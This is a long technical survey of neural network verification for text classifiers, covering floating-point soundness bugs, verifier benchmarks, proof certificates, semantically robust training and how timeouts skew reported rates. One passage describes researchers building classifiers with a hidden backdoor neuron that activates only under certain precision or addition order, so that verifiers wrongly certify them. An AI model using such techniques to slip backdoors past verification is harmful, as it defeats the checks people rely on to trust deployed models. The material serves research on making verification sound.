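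Bugs in verifiers can go unnoticed for years. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues describe one in ESBMC, a C program checker they help to develop. In 2022 and 2023, a faulty implementation of one proof technique produced many false "safe" verdicts. The developers discovered the fault only after running ESBMC on problems with known answers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in five solvers, including Z3, which DLV uses to rule out false alarms. A wrong answer from Z3 could therefore make DLV discard a real counterexample.

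### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually run neural networks in single precision, a 32-bit format that stores about seven significant decimal digits. It can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218 but not the number between them. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the result of a sum depends on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

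Suppose a margin is 0.5 minus this sum. The true margin is −0.5, but a verifier that adds in the first order gets 0.5 and wrongly reports that the property is proved. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs showing that rounding made two verifiers unsound.

Some verifiers avoid this error by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. In the example, 16,777,216 + 1 then lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the whole sum lies between 0 and 2. This range contains the true value, 1, so the verifier no longer produces the false proof.

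Outward rounding keeps the proof valid for the formula, but not necessarily for the program in use. For example, computing 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right is exact at every step, so interval arithmetic gives a range from 2 to 2. A graphics processor that starts with 16,777,216 and adds the ones separately gets 0, which is outside that range.

### Networks with a hidden switch

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build networks that fool verifiers. They added a "detector" neuron, whose weights form such a sum, to a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. The neuron's output depends on the precision or the order of addition, and a particular output switches on a backdoor that changes the predicted labels, reducing accuracy to 0.11%.

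Two of their five networks react to precision, one to 32-bit and one to 64-bit arithmetic. The other three react to the order in which numbers are added. The researchers ran these three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two types of hardware (a processor or a graphics card), and two batch sizes (one or ten images). On one graphics card setup, changing only the batch size from one to ten switched a backdoor off.

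They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. In the precision test, each configuration received the network whose backdoor activates at the precision the verifier does not use. A configuration passed if it proved none of the images robust, since the backdoor could change their labels.

| Network | Environments that triggered the backdoor | Configurations that passed |
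|---|---|---|
| Precision | Those with the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono. β-CROWN is the branch-and-bound method in the tool α,β-CROWN, and DeepPoly and DeepZ are part of the tool ERAN. Researchers have used both tools on text classifiers. The four verifiers that passed Order 2 were DeepPoly, DeepZ and their refined versions. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because these methods use wider intervals or may add terms in a different order.

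None of the eight environments triggered the Order 3 backdoor, but some possible orders of addition would. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that covers every order, and they suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. The problem is easier if the deployed program always adds in the same known order, because interval arithmetic that uses that order and the program's precision gives bounds that contain the program's result.

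All these networks come from an attacker who controls the weights, so a team that trains its own head is at less risk from them than one that downloads a head and relies on a proof that it is safe.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested how well this works using NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 properties of neural network code written in C, of which 450 hold and 462 do not. The code ranges from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. One of the false properties is that the function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases. This is true for real numbers, but in single precision the function falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at a slightly larger x.

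The study covers eight software verifiers that analyse C programs in general, not neural network verifiers such as Marabou. With 15 minutes of processor time per property, an average of 11% of their verdicts were correct, 3% were incorrect and 86% were inconclusive. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong. Most of these were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, classified ten unsafe programs as safe.

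These error rates do not apply to neural network verifiers, which solve a different problem with different methods. The study suggests that verifying a text classifier's code is still difficult. CBMC reached correct verdicts on 80 of 296 properties of control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, and the other seven tools reached none. A safeNLP head has one hidden layer of 128 units but more inputs than those networks.

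### Test problems with known answers

Most benchmarks for neural network verifiers have no independent record of the correct answers. VNN-COMP treats a property as true if no tool finds a counterexample. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, address this with VeriStress-GT, a framework that builds networks and boxes for which the answer is known in advance. They used nine constructions to make 225 robust instances.

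| Construction | Why the label cannot change | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | A solver finds the nearest change of label, and the box stops short of it | 31 |
| Constant on the box | The first layers map the whole box to one vector | 5 |
| Exclusive pairs | At least one unit in each pair is always on | 14 |
| Corner test | The margin is lowest at a corner, and every corner passes | 22 |
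| Contracting layers | Each layer shrinks the differences between inputs | 50 |
| Paired channels | The intended score is a positive constant plus terms that are never negative | 46 |
| Softmax attention | The attention output moves too little to change the label | 17 |
| Linear attention | One position in the sequence dominates, which limits how far the output moves | 18 |
| Polynomial network | A numerical search finds no change of label in the box | 22 |

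The exclusive pairs are easy to reason about by hand but can be hard for a verifier. Suppose two units receive x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1. Each input can be as low as −0.9, but the two always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1 and at least one unit is always on. A verifier that treats the units separately has to allow for both being off at once. Adding more pairs makes the instance harder without changing the answer.

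The exact-radius construction controls how close a box comes to failure. For the margin |x − 0.5| − 0.1 from the section on DLV and a box centred on x = 0, the label first changes at x = 0.4, so the exact radius is 0.4. A box with 0.999 times that radius ends at 0.3996, where the margin is 0.0004. The property is true for this box, but a tool that treats margins below 0.001 as zero would report a counterexample.

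Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers ten minutes per instance.

| Verifier | Correctly proved | Falsely called non-robust | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight false claims to numerical tolerances, and several verifiers made false claims at 0.999 times the exact radius. The answer key could also be wrong this close to the boundary. The mixed-integer solver that computes the exact radius may make numerical errors, and the answers for the polynomial instances rely on 50 runs of a search that could miss a change of label. The exact-radius and polynomial instances together make up 53 of the 225 instances.

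A separate test with boxes slightly larger than the exact radius uncovered a more serious error. One popular verifier, which the paper does not name, reported some non-robust instances as robust. With several rival labels, a counterexample exists if any rival can win. The tool checked each rival but returned only the last result, so it could miss an earlier rival that won. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The bug would not have affected an ordinary robustness property of a safeNLP head, because there is only one rival label.

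### Which instances time out?

Troxell and colleagues also measured five features of each instance and compared them with the timeouts:

- the smallest margin among sampled points of the box;
- the gap between that margin and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, relative to the size of the margin;
- the share of undecided units;
- the number of different slopes that the margin has across the box, on a logarithmic scale;
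- the effective number of input coordinates that influence the margin.

The interval gap seems to matter even when an instance is otherwise simple. The slope hardly varies in the corner-test instances, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as the gap grew. In an older benchmark of digit classifiers, the last 16 instances have gaps of at least 200,000 times the margin, far larger than in the others. Troxell and colleagues consider this the main obstacle there.

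The share of undecided units had little effect on timeouts when few coordinates influenced the margin. In a benchmark of image classifiers, seven instances could be proved by at most two of the five tools, and all seven had more than 1,000 effective coordinates. A compressed sentence embedding can have at most 30, so this difficulty should be much smaller for safeNLP heads.

Timeouts also depend on the distance from the decision boundary, so they are not a random sample of the properties. For one type of polynomial network, α,β-CROWN proved all five instances when the box ended 0.005 from a point where the label was known to change, four of the five at 0.001, and one at 0.0001.

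### Checking an answer

Users should replay a counterexample on the deployed program, because a vector that violates the property in the verifier's formula may not violate it in the code. When Manino and colleagues translated VNN-COMP networks into C, they dropped 2 of 208 properties because none of the recorded counterexamples for those two worked in the C code. Replaying can show that a counterexample is false, but it cannot confirm that a property holds.

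For that, some verifiers produce a proof certificate, which a separate program checks. The previous section proved that the margin 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 0.5) is positive by splitting at x = 0. In the case x ≥ 0, write h for the second ReLU. A counterexample would have to satisfy

0.6 − x + 2h ≤ 0, −h ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 − h ≤ 0.

Adding the three inequalities gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. In the case x ≤ 0, a counterexample needs 0.6 + 2h ≤ 0, and adding −h ≤ 0 twice gives 0.6 ≤ 0, which is also impossible. The certificate consists of the split into cases and the multipliers for each case, which are 1, 1 and 1 for the first and 1 and 2 for the second. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole box and does the additions, without repeating the search that found the split and multipliers.

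*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proof certificates for the verifier Marabou. If rounding errors have made part of a proof invalid, the check fails and the user receives a warning. Checking proofs is attractive because a checker is much simpler than a verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible.

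The program that checks a certificate can also have errors. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, replaced it with one that has formal guarantees. Their caution seems justified, since Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers for other kinds of solver. Certificates can also be very large, and a method that always kept them short would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

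Few neural network verifiers produce certificates. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for reasoning about networks in the proof assistant Lean, can check bounds from outside verifiers, but its version of the full α,β-CROWN method is unfinished. A certificate for the real-number formula also does not account for rounding in the deployed program.

Researchers can instead run a second verifier. VNN-COMP uses majority voting when tools give different answers because of numerical tolerances. Agreement makes it less likely that a bug in one tool caused the answer, especially if the tools share little code, but it does not protect against a wrong assumption that they share. The nine configurations that calculate in 64-bit precision all failed on the same backdoor for 32-bit programs, so agreement among them would not have ruled it out.

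### When the margin is far from zero

Rounding matters most when the margin is tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier that bounds how fast the margin can change with distance from an input. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search at the usual radius found no certified test image whose label could change because of rounding. The verifier did issue false certificates for specially chosen inputs, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

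This changed when Murray tampered with the classifiers, adding a bias of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two changes cancel almost exactly in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in single precision. The search then refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three classifiers, although each classifier's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

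Murray therefore requires the margin to exceed a limit on the rounding error as well as the usual limit on how far it can fall. A similar calculation is possible for a safeNLP head. Each term in a score goes through at most 160 roundings, 31 in the first layer and 129 in the second. In single precision each rounding changes a result by at most about one part in 17 million. Let A be the sum of the two scores when every input, weight and bias is replaced by its absolute value. Whatever the order of addition, rounding can then change the margin by at most about

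160 × 2⁻²⁴ × A ≈ 0.00001 × A.

If A is at most 100 throughout the box, the limit is 0.001. A box whose lowest margin is 0.5 is therefore safe from rounding errors in the head, but one whose lowest margin is 0.0004 may not be. In 16-bit arithmetic the limit rises to about 8, which is too large to be useful. A tampered head with weights in the millions would have a very large A and fail the test even in single precision.

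"Holds" only means that the margin is positive, so a user who wants this protection has to verify a larger margin. One way is to lower the intended label's output bias by 0.01 in the copy of the head given to the verifier. A proof for the copy shows that the original margin is above 0.01 everywhere in the box, which also leaves room for small numerical errors in the verifier. Even a large margin does not protect against bugs like the one that ignored all but the last rival label.

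Rounding in the encoder must be handled separately because it changes the embedding itself. A sentence's embedding usually lies on the surface of its semantic box, so rounding differences from another batch size or graphics card could push it just outside. Widening the box slightly before verification would fix this.

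## How many regions have been verified for text classifiers?

Researchers working with sentence encoders have verified as few as two boxes for a head and as many as 3,300. Most of the difference comes from the size of the boxes and how the head was trained. Casadio and colleagues produced most of these results, using the robot questions and medical queries described earlier. They do not state a time limit for their runs, so an unknown number of the properties they did not prove may have timed out.

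### The first attempt

In 2022, Casadio and colleagues used ERAN to try to verify boxes around the positive robot questions, but it proved none in any of the 35 combinations of box, encoder, head and training method they tried. Their standard head took the 384 numbers from the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and had hidden layers of 256 and 128 ReLU units, with about 132,000 parameters. The combinations included two other encoders, heads with up to five layers and as many as 500 clusters. In some runs they added up to 100,000 training points per label, sampling the positive ones from inside the boxes and the negative ones from outside.

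They suggest that the boxes were too large. The volume they report, 6.62 × 10⁻³²⁰, corresponds to a cube about 0.15 wide, whereas the largest ε-cubes ERAN could verify on these data were 0.002 wide. They also suspect that ERAN's bounds are too loose with 384 coordinates.

With the embeddings compressed to 30 coordinates, ERAN verified two small boxes, one containing six positive questions and the other three. The questions in each box were almost identical. The group of three was "who am i chatting with?", the same question without its question mark, and a version with "iwth" for "with". ERAN verified these boxes only for heads with robust training, and failed on both for heads with ordinary training.

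### Heads with ordinary training

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues compressed all embeddings to 30 coordinates and used a smaller head with one hidden layer of 128 units. The table shows how many boxes ERAN verified for heads with ordinary training. The researchers drew these boxes without using variants of the sentences.

| Boxes | Robot questions | Medical queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole class, shrunk | 0% | 0% |
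| 50 clusters | 0% | 0% |
| 100 clusters | 1.33% | 0% |
| 200 clusters | 0.52% | 2.10% |
| 250 clusters | 0.41% | 4.08% |
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 5.00% |
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 97.86% |

The cluster rates amount to very few boxes. For the robot questions, 0.41% of 250 is one box, which may contain only near-identical sentences like the two from 2022. Nearly all the successes come from ε-cubes only 0.01 wide, with about 3,000 proofs out of 3,400 for robot questions and 970 out of 989 for medical queries.

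ERAN verified 0.87% to 2.63% of the semantic boxes for the robot questions and 37.49% to 50.09% for the medical queries, depending on how the boxes were built. The highest rates correspond to about 89 robot boxes, built by inserting letters, and about 495 medical boxes, built from Polyjuice rewrites.

Much of the gap between the two data sets may arise because some negative robot questions look like positive ones. To separate the two, a head needs a boundary close to many positive sentences, and a box around one of those sentences can easily cross that boundary. Non-medical queries presumably have less in common with medical ones.

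### Do semantic boxes pass because they are small?

To test whether semantic boxes are easier to verify than ε-cubes just because they are smaller, Casadio and colleagues compared them with ε-cubes of similar average volume (ε = 0.05). On the medical data, the character-level boxes have an average volume of 7.7 × 10⁻³¹ and the cubes have an average volume of 10⁻³⁰. ERAN verified 39.71% of these boxes but only 5.00% of the cubes. The Polyjuice boxes have 200 times the average volume of the cubes, and ERAN still verified ten times as many of them. The researchers conclude that the shape of a box matters as well as its volume.

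Average volume is a weak control, however, because a few large boxes can determine it. Suppose a set contains 3,399 cubes that are 0.05 wide and one that is 0.131 wide. In 30 dimensions, the large cube has more than a million times the volume of a small one, so the set's average volume is about 10⁻³⁰, the same as for 3,400 cubes that are all 0.1 wide. A typical semantic box could therefore be much smaller than an ε-cube even though the averages match.

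The results show that average volume does not predict the verification rate, but they do not separate the effect of shape from that of typical size. A better test, which has not yet been done, would compare each semantic box with a cube of the same volume around the same sentence.

Large differences in region size clearly affect the verification rate. When ε falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the ε-cubes become a tenth as wide, and the rate on the robot questions rises from zero to 88.67%.

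### Training inside the boxes

Ordinary training adjusts a head only on the embeddings of known sentences, so the head may give the wrong label elsewhere in a box. Adversarial training also looks for points nearby where the head does badly and trains on those. Casadio and colleagues search for such points with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a point x(0), the search repeats the step

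x(t + 1) = proj_S[x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), y))].

The loss L is high when the head gives the correct label y a low score. Its gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and the sign function keeps only whether each coordinate should go up or down. The step size is γ. If the step leaves the region S, the projection proj_S moves the point back to the nearest point in S. For a box, it replaces any coordinate outside the box's limits with the limit it crossed.

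The square from the section on drawing regions gives an example of this search. Both coordinates run from 0.1 to 0.4, and the margin is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. The loss rises as the margin falls, so each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ as far as the square allows. Starting from (0.2, 0.1) with steps of 0.1, the search goes to (0.1, 0.2), then (0.1, 0.3), then (0.1, 0.4). The margin falls from 1.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and finally 0, at the corner that made the property false. Training then changes the weights to raise the margin there.

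Plain adversarial training uses an ε-cube for S and the same step size in every coordinate. Casadio and colleagues use a semantic box for S and let the step size differ between coordinates, which they call semantically robust training. As in DLV, a single step size that suits the long sides of a semantic box would overshoot the short ones.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) credits Casadio and colleagues with first arguing for the systematic use of boxes in both training and verification, although the idea of replacing ε-cubes with general boxes is older. PGD may miss the worst point in a box, so it proves nothing, and the verifier still has to check the trained head.

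### How much does training help?

Casadio and colleagues compared adversarial training with data augmentation, which adds variants of the positive sentences to the training data. The next two tables give Marabou's verification rates. All heads in the first table classify robot questions.

| Training | Test accuracy | ε-cubes, ε = 0.05 | Character-level boxes | Word-level boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
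| Ordinary | 93.57% | 1.79% | 4.88% | 11.69% |
| Added character-level variants | 93.20% | 0.72% | 8.49% | 13.90% |
| Added word-level variants | 94.59% | 0.24% | 3.87% | 11.30% |
| PGD in ε-cubes | 92.24% | 18.46% | 21.99% | 41.93% |
| PGD in character-level boxes | 92.51% | 7.37% | 30.41% | 41.93% |
| PGD in word-level boxes | 92.37% | 12.17% | 25.82% | 45.12% |

For the medical queries, Polyjuice rewrites take the place of word-level variants.

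| Training | Test accuracy | ε-cubes, ε = 0.05 | Character-level boxes | Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49% | 37.96% | 64.03% | 61.57% |
| Added character-level variants | 93.46% | 1.14% | 37.05% | 49.65% |
| Added Polyjuice rewrites | 93.19% | 5.77% | 39.00% | 38.22% |
| PGD in ε-cubes | 95.04% | 62.57% | 79.32% | 66.22% |
| PGD in character-level boxes | 95.09% | 51.70% | 77.59% | 76.58% |
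| PGD in Polyjuice boxes | 93.49% | 57.45% | 81.94% | 82.24% |

All the heads trained with PGD have higher verification rates than the ordinary heads on every kind of box, and their test accuracy stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the ordinary heads' accuracy. The highest rates are for boxes built by repeating letters, at 45.87% (about 1,560 boxes) on the robot questions and 83.48% (about 826 boxes) on the medical queries.

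Data augmentation had mixed effects on the robot questions and sharply reduced the rates on the medical queries. One possible reason is overfitting. Adding character-level variants raised the medical head's accuracy on its training data from 96.3% to 99.1% but lowered its test accuracy by one percentage point. When a head fits individual training points so closely, its scores may change steeply between them.

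Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the semantic boxes plays the key role in successful robust training. The tables support a weaker claim, because plain adversarial training gives most of the improvement in several cases. It raises the rate on the robot word-level boxes from 11.69% to 41.93%, and training in the word-level boxes adds only three points. The Polyjuice boxes are the clearest case for semantic training, since training in them gains more than 20 points, compared with less than five for plain adversarial training.

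Even this result depends on the verifier. When ERAN checked the medical heads, the one trained in ε-cubes had the highest rate on every kind of box, including the Polyjuice boxes (59.76%, compared with 57.36% for the head trained in those boxes).

Verification is also somewhat easy for the heads trained in semantic boxes, because the verifier checks the same boxes that supplied their training points. Unlike the test accuracies, the verification rates are not measured on new sentences. A rate of 82% therefore shows how well training worked on those boxes and may overestimate the rate for boxes around unseen queries.

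Training did little to help verify very large boxes. Casadio and colleagues trained heads in the shrunk class box and in the clusters, but ERAN still verified no class box and at most 6% of the 250 medical clusters. For the smallest ε-cubes, training raised ERAN's verification rate to 98.22% (about 3,340 cubes) on the robot questions and to 99.60% on the medical queries.

The researchers also tried zonotopes with CORA, which accepts them. For the medical head trained in Polyjuice boxes, CORA verified 55.73% of the zonotopes around the rewrites, compared with 29.10% of the boxes. The zonotopes are tighter than the boxes, so they leave out some of the space where a counterexample could be, but a proof for them also covers fewer vectors.

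### More false alarms

The correct label for every box in these experiments is positive. A head that labelled every vector positive would therefore reach a verification rate of 100%, but it would be useless as a filter. Any increase in the rate could come partly from the head wrongly labelling more vectors positive.

This happened in a later experiment by Casadio and colleagues, who trained heads in the boxes built from 16 mixed variants per sentence. They report precision, the share of flagged questions that are really positive, and recall, the share of positive questions that the head flags. (A footnote in their paper swaps the two formulas, but the discussion and the results fit the usual meanings.)

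For the robot questions with the usual encoder, training raised recall on the test set from 91.3% to 98.6% but lowered precision from 95.7% to 85.0%. Half of the test questions are positive, so these figures mean that the share of negative questions the head labelled positive rose from about 4% to 17%. Marabou's verification rate rose from 2.56% to 15.92%, probably in part because the head became more likely to label any question positive.

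Casadio and colleagues accept extra false alarms as the less serious mistake. But a verification rate for positive boxes is a poor measure of a filter's quality unless its false alarms are also known. On the medical queries, precision fell only slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%, while recall rose from 93.3% to 97.4%.

### Larger encoders and filtered variants

The same experiment compared three encoders. One was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 22 million parameters. The other two were versions of S-GPT, a GPT-based sentence encoder, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The table gives Marabou's verification rates.

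| Data and encoder | Ordinary training | PGD in semantic boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, 22 million | 2.56% | 15.92% |
| Robot, 1.3 billion | 0.34% | 11.27% |
| Robot, 2.7 billion | 0.35% | 11.63% |
| Medical, 22 million | 58.71% | 70.61% |
| Medical, 1.3 billion | 11.02% | 20.19% |
| Medical, 2.7 billion | 13.44% | 24.92% |

The larger encoders gave lower rates throughout. With either one, the trained robot heads also flagged more than half of the negative test questions. Casadio and colleagues connect the lower rates with volume, since the larger encoders' boxes were more than 10⁵⁰ times as large. But volumes from different encoders are hard to compare. For example, multiplying every embedding by 50 would enlarge a 30-dimensional box by a factor of about 10⁵¹, but would also move the two classes 50 times as far apart.

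Removing doubtful variants helped a little. Casadio and colleagues kept only variants whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original sentence's embedding (a similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction), then rebuilt the boxes and retrained the heads. With the smallest encoder, Marabou then verified 21.89% of the robot boxes (about 744) and 73.47% of the medical ones (about 727). Filtering had shrunk the boxes' volume by several orders of magnitude, which may account for some of this gain.

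### The competition benchmark

Casadio and colleagues published ANTONIO in 2023, hoping it would bring text problems into verification competitions. A year later they used it to produce the safeNLP benchmark. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) list safeNLP in the regular track, where a benchmark needs votes from at least half the participating teams. It was in the regular track again in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues describe it for 2026.

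The benchmark has one head for robot questions and one for medical queries, both trained with PGD in the semantic boxes. Each box encloses the letter-, word- and sentence-level variants of one positive sentence. The competition allows six hours per benchmark, so the proposers drew 1,080 boxes at random and set a limit of 20 seconds for each.

Seven of the eight tools in 2024 entered the safeNLP benchmark, as did all seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. In 2024, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 1,200 points across 12 benchmarks, so no other tool did better on safeNLP.

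The totals in the competition reports combine all the benchmarks in a track, so the 500-second runs by Duong and colleagues are more useful for safeNLP alone. In those runs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each proved 411 properties (38%), refuted 648 (60%) and left 21 undecided (2%).

In 2022, Casadio and colleagues could not tell whether ERAN's failures came from loose bounds or from real counterexamples. These counts show that on safeNLP, nearly 97% of the properties that the tools failed to prove are false. The main obstacle is therefore the combination of head and box, and a better verifier could add at most 21 proofs.

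The overall rate of 38% also depends on how many boxes come from each data set. With similar boxes and training, Marabou verified between 16% and 22% of the boxes for robot questions and between 71% and 73% of those for medical queries. A larger share of medical boxes would make the same two heads look more robust.

### Classifiers that screen for harmful prompts

Kezins and colleagues checked three classifiers, both with one box for all the harmful prompts and with a separate box for each cluster. Their exact check found counterexamples for all three classifiers in both set-ups, at both decision thresholds they tried.

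They describe this as a mathematical proof that none of the three classifiers guarantees detection throughout the harmful region. The result is exact for the boxes, but the counterexamples are vectors that no known prompt maps to, so it does not show that a harmful prompt gets past any of them.

### Networks that start from word embeddings

Casadio and colleagues also review nine earlier studies, published between 2019 and 2023, that give deterministic guarantees for text. All nine start from word embeddings and use incomplete verifiers. Their networks have roughly 100,000 to a million parameters, more than a safeNLP head, and include recurrent networks and small transformers. Five cover edits such as replacing or deleting words, and the other four use a region of fixed radius around the embeddings. Most of the studies classify film reviews or other texts with no direct bearing on safety,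 although one uses a data set of toxic comments.

Several of these studies train the network with interval bound propagation. PGD searches a region for a single adversarial point, whereas interval bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and training raises that bound. The verifier can then use the same kind of bound in its proof.

Seven further studies give probabilistic guarantees, mostly by randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label the classifier chooses most often. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, it is likely to remain the winner for all inputs within some radius. The method only requires running the network, so researchers have been able to apply it to networks with up to about a billion parameters. The guarantee covers the voting system, not the original classifier. It can also be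 wrong, with a probability that these studies set between 0.1% and 5%.

None of the text experiments described here used DLV or MaxSens. SafeNLP would be a good benchmark for comparing the two on text, because the answers to 1,059 of its properties are already known. MaxSens should prove some of the 411 true properties and report "holds" for none of the 648 false ones. If the original DLV reported "safe" for a false property, its search would have missed a counterexample.

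## How should timeouts and proportions be read?

With a limit of 500 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN left 21 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties undecided. These timeouts hardly matter, because the share of true properties is between 38% and 40% whether or not the undecided ones hold. Timeouts are far more common in other studies, and how researchers count them can change the reported rate by tens of percentage points.

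### A timeout describes the run

A timeout means that a given tool did not finish within a set time limit on a given machine. All 225 properties in VeriStress-GT are true by construction, so its instances show how much the result depends on the tool. Troxell and colleagues report that PyRAT proved all 14 instances built from exclusive pairs, in 21 seconds on average, while NeuralSAT proved only 6 of them with a limit of 600 seconds. On the 31 exact-radius instances, NeuralSAT proved 27 and PyRAT proved 19. Readers who treated a missing proof as a failure of the network would therefore have blamed different networks depending on the tool.

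Whether a tool times out can also depend on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a VNN-COMP benchmark, uses existing networks rewritten so that fewer of their ReLU units have a fixed state. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each rewritten network is equivalent to the original but harder to verify. A tool may therefore prove a property for the original and time out on the rewritten version, although both give every input the same label.

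Time limits often depend on a total time budget. With half as many boxes, safeNLP's time limit could have been 40 seconds per box within VNN-COMP's six hours, and some timeouts might have become proofs or counterexamples.

Even the way researchers schedule the runs can affect the number of timeouts. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched for the largest safe ε around images of handwritten digits. They averaged 0.10 timeouts per image when they ran one query at a time and 1.46 when they ran eight in parallel, although the networks and images were the same and both searches ended at the same values of ε. The parallel search used about twice as many queries per image, which explains only part of the increase, and each query had less memory.

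Timeouts are more common close to the decision boundary, so a property that times out probably has a lowest margin near zero. But that margin could be positive, in which case the property holds, or negative, in which case it fails.

### An invented example with two tools

In this invented example, two sound tools check the same 100 properties of one classifier. Tool A is incomplete and does not search for counterexamples. It proves 40 properties and returns "unknown" for the other 60. Tool B is complete. It proves 35, refutes 15 and times out on 50. The two tools have 30 proved properties in common.

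Together they prove 40 + 35 − 30 = 45 properties. Tool B has refuted 15, so at most 85 can be true.

| | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Possible share of true properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% to 100% |
| Tool B | 35 | 15 | 50 | 35% to 85% |
| Both together | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% to 85% |

In general, if p of n properties are proved and u are undecided, then

p/n ≤ share of true properties ≤ (p + u)/n.

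A new proof raises the lower limit, and a new counterexample reduces the upper one.

If tool B's users dropped the timeouts, they would report 35/50 = 70%. This assumes that the undecided properties are true as often as the decided ones, which nothing in the results supports. Tool A has already proved 10 of tool B's 50 timeouts. The share of true properties is therefore between 45%, if the remaining 40 are all false, and 85%, if they are all true.

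Dropping tool A's unknowns would give 40/40 = 100%. Any tool that can prove properties but not disprove them gets 100% this way, even if it proves just one.

The limits of 45% and 85% apply to these 100 properties. If the properties belong to texts drawn at random from a much larger collection, sampling error widens the range for the whole collection to roughly 35% to 92%, using a 95% margin of error at each end.

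### Counting timeouts as failures

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* counts an image as a failure if its run takes more than 120 seconds. If the tool, DeepPrism, is sound, the proportion of images verified is a lower bound on the proportion of properties that are true. It gives no upper bound, because DeepPrism is incomplete and a failed proof leaves the property undecided.

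Counting timeouts as failures also favours classifiers that are easy to verify, which are not always the most robust. Bosman and colleagues compared a digit classifier with two adversarially trained versions of it. These versions tolerated larger changes to the images, but their queries timed out 59 and 69 times as often. Counting those timeouts as failures would underestimate the robustness of the more robust networks most, and might rank them below the original.

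### Leaving timeouts out

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, excluded timeouts "for fairness" and reported how many there were. They studied circuits, parts of a network meant to reproduce its behaviour on some task. In one experiment, they used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output while the activations of the remaining parts vary over a continuous range.

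The researchers compared circuits found by two common methods, which set the activations outside the circuit either to zero or to their averages during the search. For small colour photographs, 31 of the 100 cases timed out. The reported rates of 46.4% and 33.3% correspond to 32 and 23 robust circuits out of the remaining 69. The last column of the table shows what the rates could be if the excluded cases were included.

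| Images | Method | Reported rate | Cases excluded | Possible rate for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Zero | 46.4% | 31% | 32% to 63% |
| Photographs | Average | 33.3% | 31% | 23% to 54% |
| Digits | Zero | 58.0% | 12% | 51% to 63% |
| Digits | Average | 55.7% | 12% | 49% to 61% |

The excluded cases could reverse the order of the two methods on either set of images. The uncertainty may be smaller than this suggests, because Hadad and colleagues dropped a case if either method's check timed out, even if the other method's check finished. Readers can calculate the possible ranges only because the paper reports its timeout rates.

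Excluding timeouts can make the measured proportion of true properties too low or too high. Troxell and colleagues note that attacks often expose false properties quickly. When they do, most of the timeouts are true properties, and excluding them makes the proportion too low. The proportion will be too high if counterexamples are hard to find but most true properties are easy to prove.

If researchers drop each classifier's timeouts separately, they compare the classifiers on different sets of properties and leave out more hard cases for the classifier with more timeouts.

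### Smaller boxes, higher rates

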